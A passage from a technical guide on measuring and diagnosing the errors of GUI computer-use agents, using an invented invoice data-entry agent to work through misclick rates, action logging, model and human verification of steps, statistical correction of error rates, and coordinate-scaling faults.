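| Missed a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Incorrect interface element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 50 | 23.1% |
| Wrong target, such as the wrong file or cells | 40 | 12.7% |
| Incorrect value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Lack of knowledge | 31 | 22.9% |
| Misunderstood the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
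| Failed to stop | 13 | 11.1% |

Ineffective actions account for 68 of the 518 labels, or 13%, far below 72.3%. Grounding failures are the largest group, at 20%. The labels come from cases chosen for a benchmark, so these shares are only a rough guide to how often each error occurs in practice.

The right-hand column may matter more to someone who runs an agent on data entry. Agents recovered comparatively well after an ineffective action, where the unchanged screen is a strong hint that something went wrong. They did much worse after working on the wrong file or cells, or entering an incorrect value. The errors that are easiest to count are therefore also among those agents are most likely to fix by themselves.

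Misclicks played a smaller role in an audit of benchmark results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. Of the 122 runs that really were failures, 39.3% went wrong in verification, meaning that the agent ignored feedback, stopped too early or checked badly, and 35.2% went wrong in planning. Execution and grounding together caused 13.9% of the failures, and grounding alone caused 7.4% (9 runs).

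This is good evidence against relying on the misclick rate alone, but weaker evidence that misclicks are rare. Dong and colleagues gave each failed run a single cause, the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful. If an agent had a workable plan but kept repeating an action that did nothing, they counted this under verification, so a missed click repeated 20 times could be counted there too. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two AI models' agreement score on the causes of failure was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

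This kind of repetition was the largest category, accounting for 36 of the 122 failures (29.5%). In one run the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues point out that a program could flag such runs without using a model, by looking for repeated actions between identical screens. They did not test one, and they warn that slow pages would trigger it. Still, repetition is easy to count and made up a large share of the failures, which is the best argument for tracking the no-effect and repeat rates.

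The audit also found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the automatic checker rejected a valid answer. In the other 7, the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 22%.

An operator who automates the wrong-value check will face the same problem. A checker that compares text letter by letter will mark "Ashby Limited" as wrong when the invoice has "Ashby Ltd". More encouragingly, the audit found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs of WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows that checks specific records and fields in a business database, much as an invoice check would.

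Dong and colleagues looked only at runs scored as failures. A run that saved a wrong value and passed its check would not be in their sample, so silent errors are probably more common than these percentages suggest.

### Which rates move in the invoice example

The table below relates the rates to some kinds of failure an invoice agent might have. It applies when the operator finds failed actions by looking for unchanged screens.

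| What the agent does | Rates that move | Rates that stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps clicking a dead button | No-effect, repeat, returning screens, recovery, extra steps | Misclick, wrong-value |
| Goes back and forth between two screens | Returning screens (with a long window), extra steps | No-effect, repeat, wrong-value |
| Opens the wrong menu by a misclick, closes it and tries again | Misclick, extra steps | No-effect, repeat, wrong-value |
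| Selects a neighbouring value by a misclick and saves it | Misclick, wrong-value | No-effect, repeat, returning screens, recovery, extra steps |
| Misreads the invoice and accurately selects the wrong value | Wrong-value | All the others |
| Stops checking saved invoices | Unchecked-completion, extra steps (which fall) | Misclick, no-effect, repeat |

The redesign of the invented company's tax dropdown caused the fourth kind of failure. Suppose that on an ordinary day, half of the agent's 200 misclicks hit empty space, and another 20 clicks reach the right element but get no response. That makes 120 no-effect clicks out of 20,000. The agent repeats 15% of them unchanged and recovers from 75%. Each repeat also fails, so the same screen appears a third time. The agent takes 10 clicks per invoice, where a clerk would need 9. It never reopens an invoice after saving it, and 10 invoices a day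 end up with a wrong value.

| Rate | Before the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misclick rate | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| No-effect rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Repeat rate | 15% | 15% |
| Invoices in which a screen came back three times | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Recovery rate | 75% | 75% |
| Extra clicks per invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Unchecked-completion rate | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong-value rate | 0.5% | 12.4% |

Six of the eight rates don't change. The screen looks the same as it would after a correct click, so the agent has no reason to retry. It makes the same wrong click on the next invoice that needs a tax rate, but the repeat rate excludes that click because it covers only retries after an action that appeared to fail.

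The recovery rate would fall after the redesign if the operator counted every failed click, not just those that left the screen unchanged. Before the redesign, the agent made 220 failed clicks a day, of which 200 were misclicks and 20 got no response. If it recovered from 75% of these, it made 165 recoveries. After the redesign, there are 456 failed clicks a day and about 162 recoveries, because the agent corrects none of the 240 new misclicks, and the recovery rate drops to 36%. The repeat rate, counted the same way, falls from 15% to 7%, which looks like an improvement.

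## Recording and judging each action

To count every failed click, including those that change the screen, an operator needs a record of what the agent meant to click and what it actually clicked. The operator also needs a way to judge each click without an answer key, because no one has entered the same 2,000 invoices by hand for comparison.

### The log entry

*OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for GUI agents, logs the model's reasoning, its actions and a screenshot at each step. These logs are enough to replay a run, but they don't show which element received a click. The invented entry below adds the missing fields. It records the agent's seventh click on an invoice after the tax dropdown was redesigned.

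| Field | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and step | Invoice 0412, click 7 | Links a bad click to the ledger entry that needs correcting |
| Intended target | "20%" in the tax list | Gives one half of the misclick comparison |
| Element under the pointer | "5%" in the tax list | Gives the other half |
| Expected effect | Tax field reads "20%" | Gives a later check something exact to look for |
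| Coordinates | Model chose (640, 410); tool clicked (960, 615) | Separates the model's mistakes from the tool's |
| Screen size and scaling | Screenshot 1280 × 720; screen 1920 × 1080; factor 1.5 | Lets the operator redo the conversion |
| Window with focus | "New invoice", accounting software 8.2 | Exposes pop-ups, and dates a redesign |
| Times | Screenshot 09:14:07.2; click 09:14:10.9 | Shows how old the model's view of the page was |
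| Screens before and after | Two images, two copies of the page structure | Lets a person or a model judge the click later |
| Versions | Agent model, prompt 31 | Shows which change came just before a new failure |
| Verdict | Misclick, from target comparison version 3 | Feeds the misclick rate |

In this entry, 640 × 1.5 is 960 and 410 × 1.5 is 615, so the tool converted the position correctly and the model picked the wrong point. If the tool had clicked (640, 410) on the full-size screen, the fault would have been in the tool. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in an agent installed as an Android app. When a prompt mixed pixel positions with positions on a normalised scale, the model copied the pixel values.

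The agent clicked 3.7 seconds after the screenshot. If misclicks are much more common when this gap is long, the page is probably changing before the click arrives.

### Finding the element under the pointer

Hit-testing means asking the browser or operating system which element lies at a given point. In a browser, a script can call `document.elementFromPoint`, or it can listen for the click and record the element that received it. Listening is more reliable because a banner can move the page between the test and the click. Windows and macOS offer similar look-ups through their accessibility interfaces.

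A click on the Save button may register on the small icon inside it, so the script should report the button that contains the icon. Browsers may draw the open list of a standard dropdown outside the page, where a script in the page can't tell which option the pointer is on. For the tax rate dropdown, the operator should therefore also log the field's value after the click.

An agent's own display can interfere with looking up elements in the accessibility tree. Coati shows its progress in a window on top of the app, and Android marks everything under a touchable window as invisible. While the window could receive touches, the tree kept only 2 of 63 entries. After Ying and colleagues let touches pass through the window, the tree kept 62.

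Some software exposes no elements, for example when the agent works through a remote desktop, so a model has to name the element from the screenshot and the coordinates. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for judging agents' runs, one of the four model roles does this job. The log should mark such entries as estimates, because models can be poor at locating elements from images. When Ying and colleagues had a model map 14 phone screens from pictures alone, its tap point fell inside the right element for only 26.4% of the elements.

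### What OpenTelemetry covers

A team can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the details of model and agent calls, but they are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21.

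An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span as the record of a single agent call. Its fields include the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, the type of any error, the model the software requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ, as in the page's examples of "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response, so an operator who logs both may notice when a vendor replaces the model behind a general name.

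The list has no fields for click coordinates, the element hit, the focused window, screen scaling, screenshots or the intended target, so the team has to add them, along with the invoice number. If the team records the model's messages, they may contain the intended target. The team may be able to store its verdicts in a standard form, since Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists an "evaluation event" among the additions in version 1.38.

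The standard error field stays empty when the agent selects 5% instead of 20% in the tax dropdown, because software fills it in when an operation ends in an error, and this one doesn't. A dashboard built only on the standard fields would show 400 successful tool calls a day.

### Storing screenshots

A screenshot of an invoice form can show names, addresses and bank details. OpenTelemetry warns that model messages are likely to contain personal data, and makes recording them optional. Screenshots deserve at least the same caution. In the EU and the UK, data protection law requires the operator to keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it.

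Coati sends screenshots to model providers. Ying and colleagues point out that removing sensitive details from the log stored on the phone doesn't protect those copies, and they recommend using only trusted providers.

Storage is a smaller problem. Suppose the invented company saves one 300-kilobyte screenshot after each click, which also serves as the "before" picture for the next click. At 20,000 clicks a day, that is 6 gigabytes daily, or 1.5 terabytes over 250 working days. The text fields take up far less room, so the company could keep them for a year and delete most images after a few weeks. But it should keep the images for longer than a failure is likely to go unnoticed.

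After that, it makes sense to keep the images of clicks that a check flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. Keeping only the flagged ones would save more space, but nobody could find out what the check had missed. The company can also black out bank details before saving an image, as long as the fields it wants to check stay readable.

### Comparing targets and screens

The easiest check is to compare the element the agent intended to click with the one that received the click. If the agent names elements in its structured actions, a program can do this for every click with almost no compute. Matching is harder when the agent describes the element in free text, because "the save button" should match a button labelled "Save invoice" but not one labelled "Save as draft". In data entry, the agent uses the same few dozen controls all day, so a short list of accepted names for each page will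 cover most clicks.

This check catches the tax dropdown failure because the log has 20% in one field and 5% in the other. It misses wrong choices, such as a misread tax rate, because both fields then contain 5%.

Comparing the screens before and after a click, which is how the no-effect rate is measured, also works for agents that write no reasoning, but it would not catch any of the 240 wrong tax rates.

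### Checking a stated effect

A stronger check is to test whether the screen changed as the agent expected. The agent records the expected effect before it acts, and a rule or a model then looks for it. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge from two consecutive screenshots whether an action had achieved a stated purpose. For the negative examples, they used the purpose of a different action, which is probably easier to reject than a click on a neighbouring tax rate. VeriGUI, the model from Zhang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison.

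Whether an action passes the check depends on how precisely its intended effect is stated. If the tax field shows 5%, the action fails against "the tax field reads 20%" but passes against "a tax rate appears". When a field has a readable value, a simple rule can compare it with the stated effect without a model.

When a model judges the action, its instructions also matter. The prompt in *EchoPath* (2026), a system that lets agents replay earlier work, tells the model not to accept an edit just because the requested text is visible, but also to check for extra or missing characters and signs of unsaved changes. By contrast, *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tells its model to accept an adjusted value if it is very close to the target. That may be reasonable for a photo's brightness, but it would be a bad rule for an invoice.

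Comparing the result of an action with the effect the agent stated can't catch a misread invoice either. An agent that reads 20% as 5% will enter 5% and expect the field to show 5%, so the result will match. Catching the error requires a model or person who can see the original invoice.

### How Coati's VerifyLoop works

VerifyLoop is the part of Coati that checks actions. For a step that needs reasoning, Coati's main model writes an action and its expected result. After the phone carries out the action, a faster model compares the before and after screens with the expected result and returns one of five outcomes. Ying and colleagues define the outcomes and responses below, and the last column applies them to the invented invoice agent.

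| Outcome | What the check finds | Response | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | The expected change happened | Continue from the new screen | The tax field reads "20%" |
| FAILED | The action had no effect, or the expected state is missing | Tell the main model and plan again | The tax list stays closed |
| DRIFTED | The agent is on a screen that doesn't fit the task | Recover from there or stop | The supplier settings open |
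| UNEXPECTED | The screen changed, but differently from the prediction | Reason again from the new screen | A duplicate-invoice warning opens |
| UNKNOWN | The evidence is too thin | Look again without assuming success | The page is still loading |

Selecting the wrong tax rate could count as FAILED, because the expected state is missing, or as UNEXPECTED, because the screen changed differently than expected. An operator who adapts this scheme should therefore look for misclicks under both labels. UNKNOWN clicks can be handled like clicks with unknown targets.

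VerifyLoop also counts consecutive failures of the same kind of action on the same target and screen, so that the agent doesn't retry forever. Waiting doesn't affect the count, but any successful action resets it. The count would never build up on the tax dropdown, because the agent makes several successful clicks before it reaches the dropdown on the next invoice.

Coati takes simple steps by a fast route, on which a small model chooses from a list of elements instead of generating coordinates. The check on this route needs no extra model call:

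- The phone divides the screenshots from before and after the action into a coarse grid and finds the cells whose brightness changed.
- It compares the text of the elements and reads the state of the target, such as whether a switch is now on.
- It adds this evidence to the small model's next request. The model then judges the last action in the same reply in which it chooses the next one.

Conclusive evidence from the phone overrides the model. The phone reports "no change" only when no cell changed. Any change on or beside the target counts as evidence that the action worked, because tapping a plus button may change only the number next to it.

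A wrong tax rate would pass that test. An operator who uses the fast route for data entry should therefore rely on the text and the target's state, and use the grid only to find clicks that did nothing.

Ying and colleagues measured VerifyLoop's effect on whole tasks, using 116 phone tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, but don't report how many individual steps it judges correctly. Without VerifyLoop, 9 of 112 completion claims were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of 299 (5.4%) with it. With so few false claims, chance could explain this difference. The 61 claims that VerifyLoop rejected along the way are better evidence of its effect, because the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks.

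Some of the remaining errors were not visible on screen. In one task, a tap near the end of the brightness slider made the slider look full but left the setting slightly below its maximum. Coati failed that task in all three trials.

### How accurate model judges are

A model can also judge a step using the whole task and the steps that followed, which lets it catch wrong choices as well as misclicks. This costs more and isn't very reliable yet.

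Ma and colleagues found that much of the difficulty in judging an action is seeing what it changed. They examined 223 failed desktop runs by hand and attributed 61 to wrong verdicts on individual steps. In 43 of those, the judging model missed or misread a change on the screen. In the other 18, it saw the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Wrong verdicts were especially common in spreadsheet tasks, where they accounted for 23 of the 37 failures in LibreOffice Calc.

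Their remedy separates describing what changed from judging the action. A program compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that changed. A model then describes each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as a new time on the clock. It is given the location of the click but not the agent's intention, so that it describes what happened rather than what the agent intended. A second call receives the intention and gives the verdict. This raised the share of correct verdicts from 80.4% to 87.5% and made each step between 18% and 31% slower, depending on the benchmark.

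A single accuracy figure is of limited use when nearly all steps are correct. For the invented invoice agent, a judge that approved every click would be right 99% of the time but find no misclicks. The operator needs both sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity, which is the share of correct steps that it does not flag. Precision, the share of flags that mark real errors, depends on both figures and on how common errors are.

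Two benchmarks from the past year measure these figures on individual steps:

- *CUARewardBench* (2025) has human labels on 346 key actions from desktop runs, and a step counts as correct if it helped the run succeed. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, used it to compare their own judge with others. Their results imply that nearly half of the labelled actions were bad.
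- Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, with labels on all 5,634 steps of 278 runs. About 500 of the steps were errors. They deliberately kept runs whose outcome was hard to tell from the screenshots.

Shang and colleagues treat a good step as the positive case, so the table below swaps their columns to treat an error as the positive case. The specificities for CUAStepBench are calculated from its precision and recall, with 500 as the number of errors. The last column shows what the precision would be if 1% of steps were wrong.

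| Judge | Benchmark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first prompt | CUARewardBench | 61.6% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | CUARewardBench | 86.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 2% |
| Shang and colleagues' judge | CUARewardBench | 73.9% | 87.8% | 84.1% | 6% |
| SeekJudge with large models | CUAStepBench | 43.0% | about 95.6% | 48.7% | 9% |
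| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | CUAStepBench | 12.6% | about 99.4% | 66.7% | 17% |

A judge with 88% precision in the benchmark could therefore be wrong in 93% of its flags in production. Precision drops almost entirely because errors are much rarer there, not because the judge gets worse, since it still flags the same share of correct steps.

With a different prompt, GPT-5 caught far more errors but also flagged more than a third of the correct steps. More often, judges accept too many incorrect steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of the steps taken by agents that call software tools directly, and found that the models may lean towards positive labels.

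These figures cover every kind of bad step, and deciding whether a step helped is harder than deciding whether a click hit its target. A verifier that compares elements should do considerably better on misclicks. GPT-5 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may be more accurate.

A judge can also be more accurate if it is allowed to leave some runs undecided. *VeriCUA* (2026), which judges whole tasks, gave a verdict on 78% of desktop runs from OSWorld, and 88.7% of those verdicts were correct. An ordinary model judge that had to decide every run was correct on 73.4%. The undecided runs were probably the harder ones, and people would have to review them.

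### Auditing a random sample

People are the most expensive judges, so they can check only a sample. For each click in the sample, an auditor looks at the intended target, the element hit and the two screens, and applies the same counting rules as the verifier. The auditor shouldn't see the verifier's verdict before judging the click. The auditor needs the original invoice to measure wrong choices as well.

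The sample has to be random. If staff check only the invoices that suppliers complain about, they will tend to miss errors that suppliers don't notice. Spreading the audited clicks over many invoices is less convenient than auditing the same number on a few, but it gives a better estimate because clicks on one invoice tend to go wrong together.

People make mistakes too. On whole runs from CUAStepBench, a human expert reached a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 84.1%. Checking whether a click landed on "20%" is much easier than judging those hard cases, but two people should still label part of the sample independently. If they often disagree, the counting rules probably need work.

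### Correcting the misclick rate

Suppose the invented company's verifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. None of the judges in the table above does as well on both. The verifier flags most of the real misclicks, plus 2% of the correct clicks:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a true misclick rate of 1%, the share of clicks flagged is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.68%. Of the 536 clicks flagged each day, 140 are misclicks and 396 are false alarms, so only about 26% of the flags are correct.

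Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Here it gives (0.0268 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.68, or 1%.

| | Before the redesign | After |
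|---|---|---|
| Misclicks | 200 | 436 |
| Misclicks flagged | 140 | 305 |
| Correct clicks flagged | 396 | 391 |
| Observed rate | 2.68% | 3.48% |
| Corrected rate | 1.00% | 2.18% |

The true rate more than doubles after the redesign, but the observed rate rises by only 30%, because most flags are false alarms and their number hardly changes. The correction recovers the true rate, but it can't identify which flags are real.

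The corrected rate also depends heavily on the specificity. If the company assumed a specificity of 98.5% when it was really 98%, the corrected rate before the redesign would be 1.7% instead of 1%. If it assumed 97.5%, the rate would be 0.3%. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity would matter less, moving the rate to about 0.9% or 1.2%. If the formula gives a negative number, the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small, and the operator should not confidently report a rate of zero.

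### Measuring the verifier's errors

Published figures are far too rough for this, so the company has to measure both inputs on its own clicks. Sampling flagged and unflagged clicks separately is the most efficient way to do so. Suppose that before the redesign, auditors check 200 of the 536 flagged clicks and find 52 misclicks, or 26%. They also check 1,000 of the 19,464 unflagged clicks and find 3 misclicks. Scaled up to the full day, these results imply about 140 flagged misclicks and 58 missed ones, for a sensitivity of about 70%.

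The 200 flagged clicks are enough to place specificity between roughly 97.8% and 98.2%. Sensitivity is much less certain, plausibly anywhere from 45% to 92%, because the estimate depends on only three missed misclicks. The company can narrow that range by adding more unflagged clicks to the sample each week, as long as nothing important changes in the meantime.

An average sensitivity can also hide the fact that the verifier fails every time on one element. Suppose the verifier is a model that looks at screenshots and can't tell "5%" from "20%" in the small print of the redesigned form, so it misses all 240 misclicks on the tax dropdown. The number of flags falls slightly, from 536 to 528, and the corrected rate falls from 1.00% to 0.94%, while the true rate is 2.18%. Another audit of 1,000 unflagged clicks would reveal the problem, because it would find about 15 misclicks instead of 3, 12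 of them on the tax dropdown.

A new agent model can make the correction inaccurate even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose half of the old model's misclicks were wide misses, of which the verifier caught 90%, and half were near misses, of which it caught 50%. The new model makes only near misses, and its true misclick rate is 0.5%. The verifier's sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 50%, so a correction that still uses 70% gives a rate of 0.35%. The new model is better, but the company would overestimate the improvement. A new model may also describe its targets more vaguely, which can change the verifier's specificity. The company should therefore repeat the audit after any change to the agent's model, its prompt or the verifier, and after any software redesign it knows about.

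## Finding the failure that repeats, and its cause

On the first day after the redesign, the invented invoice agent's log contains 436 misclicks. One fault on the tax dropdown causes 240 of them, and the other 196 are ordinary slips. The operator can't tell from a single log entry whether a misclick came from a repeated fault or was an ordinary slip, so they have to group similar errors and compare each group with its own baseline. When a group clearly exceeds its baseline, the positions and times in its log entries often point to the cause.

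### Failure signatures

A failure signature has four features (application, page, element and kind of error), and the operator can usefully add the agent version, since the log holds all five. For the tax dropdown, the signature would be accounting software 8.2, "New invoice", tax list, misclick and prompt 31. The operator should rank signatures by failures per use, because ranking by raw count would favor the most-used buttons.

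An element's visible label (such as "Tax rate") is a safer name for it than its internal identifier, because many web pages generate a new identifier for the same field each time they load.

It also helps to group misclicks both by the element the agent meant to click and by the element that received the click. Suppose a notification covers the bottom of the form, so the agent's clicks on Save, Next and Attach file all hit the notification. Grouping by intended element splits these misclicks into three small groups, while grouping by the element hit puts them in one large group. The tax dropdown is easier to find by intended element, since clicks meant for 20% land on 5% and clicks meant for 5% land on 0%.

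The operator should count affected invoices as well as clicks. *Ecdysis* (2026), a system that repairs the software around an agent's model, prioritizes groups of failures that cover at least two different tasks, because repeats within one task may only reflect something odd about that task. An agent that clicks a dead icon once on each of 12 invoices will probably fail on the thirteenth too, whereas 12 clicks on the icon in one invoice may not mean there is a problem with the next. A group that covers two invoices is worth reading, but an alarm needs a stricter threshold.

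### How the average hides a failing element

The tax dropdown receives 400 of the agent's 20,000 daily clicks, or 2%. After the redesign, 60% of those clicks miss, while the other 98% of clicks keep their misclick rate of 1%:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.18%

A failing element raises the overall misclick rate by its share of clicks multiplied by the rise in its own misclick rate. Here, that is 0.02 × 59 percentage points, or 1.18 points.

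An increase of that size is easy to see. With 200 independent misclicks expected a day, the overall rate would fall between about 0.86% and 1.14% on 95% of days by chance alone. But if the dropdown were used only 40 times a day, it would have 24 misclicks instead of the expected 0.4, and the overall rate would be about 1.1%, still inside that range.

### Signatures that are too coarse or too fine

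The table shows what happens to the tax dropdown failure under four signatures, assuming that the entry page receives 16,000 of the daily clicks and that the invoices with a tax rate come evenly from 200 suppliers.

| Signature | Expected misclicks a day | After the redesign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and kind of error | 200 | 436 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus page | 160 | 396 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus element | 4 | 240 | 60 |
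| The same, plus supplier | 0.02 for each supplier | 1.2 for each supplier | 60 |

The first two signatures are too coarse because they mix the failing dropdown with thousands of successful clicks. The last one is too fine: the ratio is still 60, but most of the 200 groups contain no more than two misclicks, so each looks like an isolated slip. Including exact pixel coordinates or an invoice number in the signature would split the failure up in the same way. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to store every field and run the count at several levels.

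Grouping by agent version can also split one repeated failure across several groups. If a team edits its prompt every day, each count would restart with every edit. The version is most useful for comparison once a group has appeared. If prompts 30 and 31 are running side by side and only prompt 31 fails on the tax list, the prompt is the likely cause. If both fail, the page or the tool is more likely to be the cause.

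Some errors, such as misread invoices, have no element to group by, so a model has to sort them by description. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), the model first writes down the most likely cause of the failure and compares it with the description of every existing group. It opens a new group only if none fits, and it renames a group whose description would cause later sorting mistakes.

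Sorting by description can still leave a lot to read. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations on 10 benchmarks and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes, or one for every 2.3 failures. The number is high partly because the benchmarks vary so much, and an agent that fills in the same form all day should produce far fewer. The system also tests its explanations by turning them into new tasks. The invoice company could do this by giving the agent a few dozen test invoices that need a tax rate and having it enter them into a copy of the accounting software.

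Steps the agent skips are harder to group because they produce no log entries. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in agents' logs, prompts its model to work out what the log would contain if the agent had performed the step, and to search for that. For invoices, the operator would search for clicks on "Attach file" and list the invoices without one.

The same instructions suggest reading 50 to 200 runs to get a first idea of what is going wrong. A sample of 50 invoices would contain about six with the tax error. A failure that affects 0.5% of invoices is much easier to miss, since even a sample of 200 has only a 26% chance of containing two or more examples. Counting signatures over the whole log is better for finding rare failures, but reading samples is better for finding those that nobody thought to log.

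### Distance and direction of misses

Once a group of misclicks stands out, the operator can measure how far and in which direction each click landed from the centre of its target. Misses scattered on all sides suggest imprecision. If every click misses by the same distance in the same direction, the coordinates are probably offset. For example, the screenshot may show only the web page while the tool measures from the top of the browser window, so that every click lands 80 pixels too high. If the distance grows across the screen, this suggests that the coordinates are scaled incorrectly.

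The operator can check for all of these by fitting a straight line to the logged clicks, separately for horizontal and vertical positions:

clicked position = offset + scale × target position

In a healthy system, the offset is close to 0 and the scale is close to 1. Imprecision scatters the points around the line but barely changes either value. The fit should include clicks that hit their targets, because a fault of a few pixels moves every click but causes misses only on small targets.

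A wide spread on a large screen isn't necessarily a fault in the tool. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software, tested agents at three resolutions from 1024 × 768 to 4K and found that they made more grounding errors as the resolution rose.

### A scaling error, worked through

Suppose a tool reports that the screen is 1920 pixels wide when it is really 2560. The model sees a target at 75% of the screenshot's width, and the tool converts that to pixel 0.75 × 1920 = 1440. On the real screen, pixel 1440 is 56% of the way across.

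| Target's position | Real pixel | Clicked pixel | Miss to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 128 | 96 | 32 |
| 25% | 640 | 480 | 160 |
| 50% | 1280 | 960 | 320 |
| 75% | 1920 | 1440 | 480 |

A wide button near the left edge would still work, so the fault could look like a problem with particular buttons on the right. The clicks also never go past pixel 1920, so the right-hand quarter of the screen has none. An operator can spot that gap on a plot of all clicks without knowing the targets.

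*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a case in an agent that came second in a competition on live websites. The model's interface shrank each 1920 × 1080 screenshot before the model saw it, but the code treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size screenshot, so every click landed at about three quarters of its intended coordinates. In the first full run, none of the 1,312 clicks fell to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810.

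To confirm the cause, Han sent the model an artificial image with six markers at known positions. Matching those positions required multiplying the model's coordinates by about 1.32 horizontally and 1.35 vertically, close to the expected 4/3. With a 1440 × 810 image, the factors were about 1.01 and 0.99. The agent now shrinks its own screenshots to that size and measures the ratio to the real window while it runs. After the change, it clicked within 5 pixels of three targets that it had missed by 122 to 189 pixels.

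On 24 development tasks, the number completed successfully rose from 8 to 20, and the share that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version contained other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the scaling fix, since misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping. Someone who looked only at the failed tasks could easily have blamed the model for the failures.

*GUI-Primitives* (2026) found a similar fault in GPT-5, which returned coordinates for a shrunken version of a 4K screenshot. It also found a different pattern in an older model, Llama-3.2-V, which returned (0, 0) on about 46% of the diagnostic tests, wherever the target was. An operator who plots the clicks and sees many on exactly the same pixel should suspect a default value.

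Scaling faults can be harder to recognise if the tool infers the units from the numbers it receives. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), positions run from 0 to 1000 in both directions, but if either number is above 1000, the tool treats both as pixels. If a model wrongly sends pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen, a click meant for pixel (1200, 540) lands correctly, but one meant for (900, 540) lands 90% of the way across, at horizontal pixel 1728. Neither click raises an error, and the misses occur mostly in the left half of the screen.

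An operator can test the pointer without using a model. *HIDAgent* (2026), a toolkit that controls devices by acting as a mouse and keyboard, moves the pointer between two known points when first connected and compares the screenshots. This is a good test to repeat whenever someone changes the display.

### Clicks that land on a neighbour or a lookalike

Many misses don't fit any of these patterns because they land on another control. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models on five sets of screenshots. Between 74% and 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element instead of the background. For a typical model, random clicks would have hit one only 23% to 39% of the time.

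Different models also tended to click the same wrong element. Among the tests that at least two models got wrong, 55% to 79% had an element that more than one of them clicked by mistake. So replacing the model may not fix a repeated misclick on a confusing page. The models were mostly small open ones tested on fixed screenshots, so the percentages may be lower for the best current agents.

Before looking for a cause, the operator should check that the clicks are really wrong. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined clicks that a grounding benchmark had rejected and found that some had the right effect, for example because a second button did the same thing. This was true of about 21% of the rejected clicks from the stronger models it audited. If clicking the label "Paid" also ticks its box, a large group of "misclicks" on that label comes from a fault in the counting rule.

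Each missed click on the invented tax dropdown lands one row away, 24 pixels from the target. Clicks on other fields show no shift, which rules out a screen-wide offset or scaling error. The log has already shown that the tool converted the model's coordinates correctly, and screenshots taken just before the clicks show that the list had not moved. The model names the right option but gives the wrong position for it. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) calls this "location hallucination" and gives the example of a model that correctly described the menu items above and below its target but gave coordinates that didn't match.

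The best remedy is to stop using coordinates for that field. WebFovea has a separate action for standard dropdowns because the agent's screenshots didn't show the open lists. Before it had this action, the agent clicked the same dropdown nine times in one task and gave up. The new action finds the dropdown and sets the option by name. It tries an exact match first, then ignores small differences in spelling, and finally accepts an option that contains the requested text.

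That last step would be dangerous for tax rates. If the list calls the 5% rate "Reduced (5.0%)", a search for "5%" could select "15%". The invoice company should require an exact match from a list of approved names and read the field back afterwards.

### Faults in the software around the model

The offset and scaling errors come from the tools that connect the model to the screen. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in 40 open-source agents for the web, desktops and phones. They collected about 2,000 problem reports, selected 208 candidates and confirmed 99, partly by running 62 tasks 20 times each. They then looked for each confirmed fault in the other 39 agents and counted every case they could reproduce. This gave 335 failures, which they published as a library called MALVA.

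The failures fall into 11 patterns, and 90% of the applications had more than one.

| Stage | Pattern | Applications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen (88 failures) | Observation hallucination | 33% | An agent tapped element 70 on a screen with 66 elements |
| | Target grounding error | 38% | A tool rejected a usable control because something covered its centre |
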